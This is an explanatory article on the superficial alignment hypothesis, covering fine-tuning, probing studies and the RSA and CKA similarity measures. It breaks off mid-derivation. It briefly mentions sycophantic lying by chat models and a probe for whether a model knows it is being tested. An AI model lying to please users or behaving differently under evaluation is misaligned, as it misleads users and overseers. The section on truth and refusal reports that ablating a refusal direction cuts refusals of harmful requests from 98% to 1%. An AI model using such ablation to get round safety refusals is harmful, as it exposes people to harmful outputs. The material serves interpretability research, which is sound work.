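# Evidence for superficial alignment from output and representation similarity, and how it compares with feature-level evidence

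## Base models, fine-tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a large language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly selects a style of answering. Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after this later training. Some compare the text the two versions produce, others compare their internal activations, and more recently some compare individual learned features. How consistent the results are depends on what each method can detect and on what "superficial" means, which varies from paper to paper.

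Here, a base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. A fine-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further, whatever the task. An aligned model, or chat model, is one fine-tuned on instructions, human preferences or both so that it acts as an assistant.

### From a context to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far (the context), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

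Most such models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then adds two updates to that vector. An attention block computes one of them from the vectors at the same and earlier positions, which is how a word's vector comes to reflect its context. A feed-forward block computes the other from the position's own vector alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step for layer $\ell$ as

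$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's representation at layer $\ell$. After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so that they become probabilities:

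$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

The running sum affects every layer-by-layer comparison of models. If training changes what layer 3 adds, the change carries through every later layer unless something cancels it, so a difference seen at layer 20 may have started much earlier. Two models can also differ considerably in their middle layers and still give the same output probabilities if later layers undo the difference.

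To compare two sets of next-token probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the distributions match. For example, if an aligned model gives "Thank", "The" and "It" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its base model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence of the aligned distribution from the base one is 0.8 ln 4 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or about 0.91 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 1.08 nats. Because the measure is not symmetric, a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model came first.

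### What fine-tuning changes

Base models make poor assistants. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) lists their usual failures when given a question: they repeat it, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a form that people dislike. A web page containing the question could plausibly continue in any of these ways, so these failures don't show that the model lacks the answer.

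Developers typically correct this in two stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, applied to different text.

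Preference training comes next. Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned more reward, minus a penalty for drifting. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

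where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the model as supervised fine-tuning left it, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times a KL divergence. Some of the closeness that researchers later find between a model before and after preference training is therefore there by design. The penalty ties the model to its supervised version, though, and nothing comparable ties the supervised version to the base model.

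Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop, by directly raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Their derivation starts from a known solution to the penalised problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

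Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The ideal result of preference training thus only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero. This doesn't prove that alignment is superficial, because a softmax never gives exactly zero and the exponential can be very large. An advantage of 14 in $r/\beta$ multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 1.2 million, so a correct proof that the starting model would have produced once in a million tries can become the trained model's usual answer. Much of the dispute over the hypothesis is about whether such a change counts as a new ability or as better access to an old one.

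InstructGPT provides early but weak evidence both for and against the superficial alignment hypothesis. Labellers preferred its largest model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with a few worked examples 71% of the time. Prompting alone therefore closed part of the gap but left most of it.

### The hypothesis and the LIMA evidence

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated and named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

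To test the corollary, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used no preference training and called the result LIMA. Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction; the team wrote another 200 and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of instruction tasks. The prompts were diverse, but the answers were uniform in style. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against the April 2023 version of Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

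The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57% of comparisons. A cleaner comparison is with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. People tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on about a fiftieth as many examples. LIMA's training set contained no dialogues, and when the team added 30, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so it probably learned much of that ability in pretraining.

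Lin and colleagues nevertheless call this support "indirect", and they are right. The experiment included no token-by-token or layer-by-layer comparison of LIMA with its base model. The argument is that because LIMA was trained on a small dataset and readers liked its answers, the base model must already have had the competence. This also applies only to a small amount of fine-tuning, and longer training on more data might add something that LIMA lacks.

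Preference judgements are also weak evidence, because they mix style with substance, and a model with a high win rate can still score badly on a test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 worked school-mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-tuned copy got 14.7% of answers right and the mathematics-tuned copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge with the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's answers 84.4% of the time. On questions that need several steps of look-up, however, the same judge preferred the more accurate model.

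Raghavendra and colleagues also tracked the types of wrong answers as the training set grew. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, much as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. They conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best. However, they allow that the models may have either improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively, and a defender of the hypothesis could accept the second explanation fairly easily.

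Part of the trouble is the definition. A forum post titled *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* complains that the hypothesis is vague, that only the corollary is concrete, and that even there nobody has defined what it means to tune a model "sufficiently". LIMA gave safe responses to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts; is that sufficient? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make a similar diagnosis and offer a repair. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

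$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Any training examples, added weights or prompts that the program uses count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would need a long program from scratch need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team measured upper bounds, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could bring models to strong performance on some tasks. They also found that getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and that post-training cut the length needed for the same performance by orders of magnitude. On this account, the base model already has the ability but needs a long program to reach it, and alignment makes that program much shorter. The team declines to say how short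 a program must be to count as superficial.

### Three claims under one word

Even with a sharper definition of ability, the word "superficial" is ambiguous. It can mean that fine-tuning changes the model's last layers (the layer claim), that it affects few of the model's output tokens (the token claim), or that it adds no knowledge or ability (the knowledge claim). Only the knowledge claim matches the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it. Papers easily conflate the three. For instance, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents the hypothesis as a statement about style and core capabilities, then describes it as consistent with findings that changes concentrate in early tokens and in stylistic ones.

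An invented example shows how the three differ. Someone asks a base model who chairs the council of a small village, and it answers in one plain sentence that Cole does, because that was the name in its pretraining data. The village has since elected Okafor.

- One team retrains only the last two layers, and the model now names Okafor, in a page of verse. The layer claim holds. Nearly every token is different and the model has learned a fact, so the other two fail.
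- Another team's training alters all the layers, and the only visible result is that "Okafor" replaces "Cole" in the same sentence. The token claim holds alone.
- A third team's training also alters all the layers, and the model now gives the old name, Cole, in verse of a kind that the base model could already write. Only the knowledge claim holds.

In practice, style can affect correctness. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a base model that receives only the restyling part of alignment, concentrated at the first few positions, starts an answer with "To find" and then works step by step. Changing those opening tokens makes its answers more reliable. Token counts can't be used to determine whether this is a new habit or a new ability.

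Each claim needs a different test. Researchers test the layer claim with similarity scores computed at every layer. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two models' tables of pairwise similarities over the same inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotation or overall scaling. These scores show which layers differ, but not what the difference is. The direct test of the token claim is to run both models on the same context and compare their next-token probabilities, as Lin and colleagues did. That comparison gives no information about layers, and it can be used to test the knowledge claim only after judging which tokens carry knowledge.

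The knowledge claim is the hardest to test. The most direct evidence comes from benchmarks and from attempts to elicit aligned behaviour from a base model by prompting. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on frozen representations, can show whether a given kind of information is present before and after fine-tuning, but only for kinds that someone thought to label. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models at once, can find features that nobody specified in advance. But a feature that exists only in the chat model need not be knowledge, since it might instead represent that the model should refuse.

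Much of the layer-by-layer evidence also comes from a different kind of model, BERT, which Google trained to fill in masked words. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT after fine-tuning on single tasks, which were judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding answers in a passage, and parsing grammar. The top layers changed most, except that parsing changed most of the model. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found across five language tasks that fine-tuning largely kept the original spatial arrangement of the data points. Both studies predate the LIMA paper, and neither involved an assistant, instructions or human preferences. Merchant and colleagues' fine-tuned models also produced labels, answer spans or parse trees instead of writing text, so the token claim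 doesn't apply to them.

Later work on alignment cited the BERT results. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) list the study by Merchant and colleagues among earlier ones which hypothesised that fine-tuning mainly shifts and repurposes existing capabilities, but they add that "conclusive evidence for this claim remains elusive."

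## What probes find before and after fine-tuning

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the information in a base model's activations should still be there after fine-tuning. Probes can test this for one kind of information at a time.

Take parts of speech. Researchers start with sentences in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They run the sentences through the model and save the vector $h_i^\ell$ that layer $\ell$ produces for word $i$. They then train a small classifier to predict the tag from the saved vector alone, leaving the model's own weights frozen. The simplest classifier is linear:

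$$p(\text{tag} \mid h_i^\ell) = \text{softmax}(A h_i^\ell + b)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The classifier's score on new sentences shows how easily it can predict the tag from that layer. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, researchers usually train a new classifier on each version and compare the two scores.

Merchant and colleagues used two kinds of probe on BERT. One kind, the edge probe, uses a shallow neural network to predict a label from the vectors of a word or phrase, or of a pair of them. The label might be a part of speech or the relation between two named things.

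Structural probes test whether the geometry of the vectors matches the grammar of the sentence. In a dependency parse, every word except the root hangs from another word, and the distance between two words is the number of links separating them. In "The old dog barked", "old" hangs from "dog" and "dog" from "barked", so "old" and "barked" are two links apart. The probe learns one matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between transformed vectors approximates this count:

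$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

A companion probe predicts a word's depth below the root from the squared length $(Bh_i)^\top(Bh_i)$. Joining the words by their shortest predicted distances gives a tree, which researchers can compare with the correct one link by link.

### BERT after three tasks

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the 12-layer model BERT-base on each of the three tasks mentioned earlier. The first copy learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using MNLI, a dataset of over 433,000 sentence pairs, and reached 83.3% accuracy. The second learned question answering from SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia text, and scored an F1 of 89.2. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of right answers found.) The third learned dependency parsing and attached 96.3%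 of words correctly.

As baselines, they also probed BERT's embedding layer, which looks up each word piece without context, and the full BERT architecture with random weights. The table gives the edge-probe F1 for BERT-base and the change from that score in every other case.

| Probing task | BERT-base | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Embeddings only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
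| Phrase types (constituents) | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Participant properties (proto-roles) | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
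| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

Fine-tuning preserves most of the linguistic information that probes detect but loses some of it. Scores varied by about 0.5 points between probing runs, 0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint and 1.0 between pretraining runs. Merchant and colleagues call the effects of fine-tuning small and comparable to this variation. That description fits most of their results but understates the largest changes. Training on SQuAD lowers the semantic role score by 2.90 points, which is about four times the variation between fine-tuning runs and about a fifth of the full model's gain over bare embeddings.

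The structural probes gave similar results. The parsing model encoded syntax better from about layer 5 upwards, as expected from its training. The MNLI and SQuAD models encoded it slightly worse, mainly at the final layer, and the drop was larger for exact tree reconstruction than for the correlation between predicted and true distances.

### The same information in a different arrangement

Training a new probe for each model can hide a change in how the model encodes information, because the new probe adapts to the new encoding. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested both old and new probes. The probes were classifiers trained to recognise 34 semantic classes in context, such as whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. At layer 11 of the original BERT, they scored an F1 of 0.835. After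 BERT was fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, the same classifiers scored 0.072, but newly trained ones scored 0.735, so most of the information was still there in a different form. Fine-tuning on two sentence-level tasks, judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases, lowered the old classifiers' scores much less.

Zhou and Srikumar examined the rearrangement directly. Their method, DirectProbe, groups the vectors into clusters that each contain a single label and don't overlap. A linear classifier can separate the labels if each has only one cluster; otherwise the boundaries must be nonlinear. In a two-layer BERT, fine-tuning on a question-classification task with 50 labels cut the number of clusters from 399 to 51, and probe accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. In BERT-base, most tasks already had one cluster per label, and fine-tuning pushed the clusters apart by different amounts and in different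 directions while largely keeping their relative positions. A probe score can therefore rise after fine-tuning just because the model has arranged the same information in a way that is easier for the probe to separate.

Wider gaps between clusters don't guarantee better results on new data. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between clusters in the training set with those in the test set, and found that the two matched less closely after fine-tuning. The match was worst for a small BERT classifying the function of prepositions, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This was also the only case where fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1%.

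*A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT's representations without training a classifier. It took pairs of expressions that belong together, such as a pronoun and the song it refers to, and counted how often their vectors were more similar than those of mismatched pairs. Fine-tuning on real search queries raised BERT's F1 on short answers from 4.57 to 43.25, but the first five layers scored almost the same before and after on all five abilities tested. Matching synonyms and abbreviations barely changed at any layer. Resolving pronouns, recognising the type of answer wanted and finding where the answer starts and ends all improved after the fifth layer.

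### What a probe score leaves open

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned. A probe on BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, still reached a part-of-speech F1 of about 84. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about its input.

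Their remedy is a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always be tag 17. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

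Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked the least selective by this measure but the most selective by the study's other tests. It questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. This is a good objection because the random tag depends on the word's identity, which the representation carries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy.

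This problem is smaller in comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because the same kind of probe reads both models and its capacity to memorise partly cancels out. It cancels fully only if word identity is as easy to read after fine-tuning as before. Hewitt and Liang found that layers can differ in this respect. Tagging was slightly more accurate from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0).

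Even a perfectly selective probe can miss many of the changes fine-tuning makes. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes $w \cdot h + b$, so changes in $h$ at right angles to $w$ don't affect its score. If $h$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers, fine-tuning could change it in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that probes can learn to ignore everything outside their task, so they added similarity scores for whole layers. Eight stable linguistic scores are therefore no evidence about whether the model has, for example, started refusing requests.

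A preserved probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe is trained separately on the probing task, and the model's later layers may not use the direction it found. Merchant and colleagues' results fit this possibility. They found that syntax remained easy to read from fine-tuned models' activations, even though earlier error analyses had shown that such models often answer from word overlap and other shortcuts instead of syntax. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

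### Truth and refusal in aligned models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined probing with such interventions on aligned models. It compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with Meta's fully trained Instruct version, and repeated much of the work on Mistral-7B.

For truth, they averaged a model's activations over true statements and over false ones, and subtracted:

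$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

A statement's score is then $\sigma(h^\top t)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each direction was built from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth, such as statements about which country a city is in. The base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did, with differences ranging from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better. Adding or subtracting the base direction also flipped the Instruct model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers as effectively as using its own direction did.

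Refusal came out differently. Du and colleagues subtracted average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to get a direction $r$. They then either added $r$ to the activations to provoke refusals or removed it to prevent them:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, and adding the base direction made it refuse only 8%.

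In the supervised version, however, adding the base model's refusal direction produced refusals to 85% of harmless requests, so some of the mechanism does carry over. Removing that direction from the base model itself only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%, and this weak effect at the source may partly explain the poor transfer. Du and colleagues also report that the aligned model's refusal direction steers the base model, which suggests that pretraining already provides something for that direction to act on.

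Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they tested factual knowledge. They replaced individual activations from a false statement with those from a matching true one, and recorded which replacements pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The positions and layers that mattered were nearly identical in the base and aligned Llama models, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model almost always worked when transplanted into an aligned model, but transplants in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old knowledge representations and develops new ones. The new representations need not hold new facts, since the aligned model may encode familiar facts in a form that the base model can't use.

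Models' recognition of harmful requests, which is distinct from refusal, seems to transfer well from base to fine-tuned versions. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe from safe prompts. He then applied them unchanged to each developer's chat model and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the fine-tuned ones. The pairs included Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, the same two models between which Du and colleagues' refusal direction largely failed to transfer.

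Fine-tuning turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the old probes still separated the two classes. If rotation were the only cause of loss, a 30° turn would leave $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the separation. In the models trained on reasoning traces, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

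It is less certain how much these probes detect beyond alarming words. On the main test, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain such words, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from another source, the probe for base Llama scored 0.669 against 0.640 for the text-only classifier, and it flagged 35% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

Probe directions seem to rotate mostly during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks a probe direction across the training stages of the Olmo models. The direction represents whether the model is being tested. After supervised fine-tuning, its cosine similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model, or angles of about 44° and 34°. Later stages barely changed it, with a cosine similarity of at least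 0.998. This fits the drift penalty described earlier, which applies only during preference training.

Such angles mean little unless both models receive the same prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking a model to judge correctness can rotate its truth direction by almost 90° on factual tasks. If the base model receives a plain prompt and the aligned model a chat-formatted one, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the format for the effect of training.

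The truth direction that Du and colleagues tested also covers only simple factual statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood can detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user. The probes had a weak AUC of 0.74 in two Llama base models. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model, not far above chance (0.5). Post-training can therefore preserve a direction for simple facts while changing how it relates to other forms of honesty.

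### Represented but not used

Aligned models can also contain information that they don't use, and post-training can widen or close this gap. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average. Simple classifiers based on word counts also separated the texts well, so the probes may be detecting surface cues that the models never combined into a judgement about authorship.

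Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave the opposite result. Probes classified them as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training fixed the answers. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could fairly say that post-training improved access to knowledge from pretraining.

Laubrock also fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 2,000 correctly labelled examples of judging whether a human wrote a news text. The extra examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, while probe results for its representations of the texts changed little. He considers this stability largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. The reversed answers are harder to describe as a choice of style, because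 the training changed which texts the model called human.

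## How RSA and CKA score the similarity of representations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) need no labels, unlike probes. Each gives a single score for how similarly two models represent the same inputs at a given layer, so researchers can use them to test the layer claim, that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's last layers.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) measure how similarly each model represents the two inputs in each pair, then compare the two models' sets of similarities. Neuroscientists had already used RSA in this way to compare brains with each other and with neural networks. Comparing models neuron by neuron often makes no sense, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's outputs if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Two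 networks trained from different random weights may therefore do similar things with neurons in a different order.

### Computing both scores on the same inputs

Let the matrix $X$ hold the base model's activations at one layer, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ hold the fine-tuned model's activations for the same tokens. RSA starts with a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Applying it to every pair of rows in $X$ gives a square table $S^X$, and the same step on $Y$ gives $S^Y$. Each table is symmetric, and its diagonal only compares tokens with themselves, so RSA uses just the entries above the diagonal (the upper triangle). The score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of entries:

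$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(S^X_{ij},\, S^Y_{ij}\big)$$

Merchant and colleagues used cosine similarity and 5,000 randomly chosen tokens, which make about 12.5 million pairs.

Linear CKA uses dot products instead of cosines. Researchers first centre $X$ and $Y$ by subtracting each column's mean, then compute

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

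where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This formula seems to compare neurons, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator is also a comparison of inputs:

$$\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of token representations in the base model, and $YY^\top$ contains those in the fine-tuned model. The numerator is large when the same pairs are similar in both models, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Nonlinear versions of CKA gave similar results in most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

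A tiny invented example shows both calculations. A layer has two neurons, and fine-tuning simply doubles the output of the second.

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| dog | (2, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Monday | (−2, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Tuesday | (−2, −1) | (−2, −2) |

For RSA, the cosine similarities of the six pairs in the base model are 0.6 (cat–dog), −0.6 (cat–Monday), −1 (cat–Tuesday), −1 (dog–Monday), −0.6 (dog–Tuesday) and 0.6 (Monday–Tuesday). In the fine-tuned model they are, in the same order, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.69.

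For CKA, the columns already have a mean of zero. The matrix $X^\top X$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $Y^\top Y$ has 16 and 16, and $Y^\top X$ has 16 and 8. So

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{16^2 + 8^2}{\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{16^2+16^2}} = \frac{320}{373.2} \approx 0.86$$

The same change gives 0.69 on one scale and 0.86 on the other, so it's a mistake to compare an RSA score from one study with a CKA score from another. Even two RSA scores may not be comparable. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), for example, describes RSA with Euclidean distances instead of cosines.

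### Changes that leave the scores the same

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should be invariant to orthogonal transformations, which are rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons. CKA meets this requirement because an orthogonal matrix $U$ satisfies $UU^\top = I$, and therefore

$$(XU)(XU)^\top = XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

The table of dot products stays the same, so the score does too. The CKA score also stays the same when every activation is multiplied by the same number (isotropic scaling), because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

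RSA with cosine similarity shares both properties. Rotating two vectors together does not change the cosine of the angle between them. It does change their correlation, which subtracts each vector's average over its neurons, because that average changes when the vector rotates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, warn that RSA is sensitive to rotation, which is true only of some versions.

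Neither RSA nor CKA is invariant to stretching some directions more than others, as the example with the doubled neuron shows. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), has this invariance. It finds the linear combinations of neurons that correlate best between the two models, and it would give the two models in the example a perfect similarity score. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against using a score with CCA's invariance. First, they prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any such score gives the same result for every representation of full rank, so it can't distinguish between them. Second, they argue that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random weights develop similar directions of large variation, and because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance.

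"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best variant of CCA 15.1%. CKA's advantage was much smaller on transformers, where every method did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

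The possibility of reordered neurons is also a weaker reason to ignore rotation when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron probably has much the same role before and after, and it makes sense to compare them directly. Ignoring rotation can hide a real change, because the next layer depends on particular directions and its output will change unless its own weights rotate too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both CKA and the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for each input. If the cosine similarity is low and CKA is near 1, the training has mostly rotated the representation.

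### A strong feature on 1% of tokens

CKA can stay close to 1 after an important change, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model's activations at some layer vary independently along 100 directions, each with variance 1, so a typical vector has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Fine-tuning leaves these directions unchanged and adds another independent one, which might represent that a request is harmful. The new direction has strength 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest.

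On those tokens, the new feature is as large as everything else together, and the typical length of the vector rises from 10 to about 14. Over all tokens, however, its variance is only $10^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.99$, slightly less than that of each old direction. With $n$ tokens, and enough of them for chance correlations to be negligible, $X^\top X$ has 100 diagonal entries equal to $n$. The matrix $Y^\top Y$ has the same entries plus one of $0.99n$, and the nonzero part of $Y^\top X$ is again 100 entries of $n$. The $n$'s cancel, leaving

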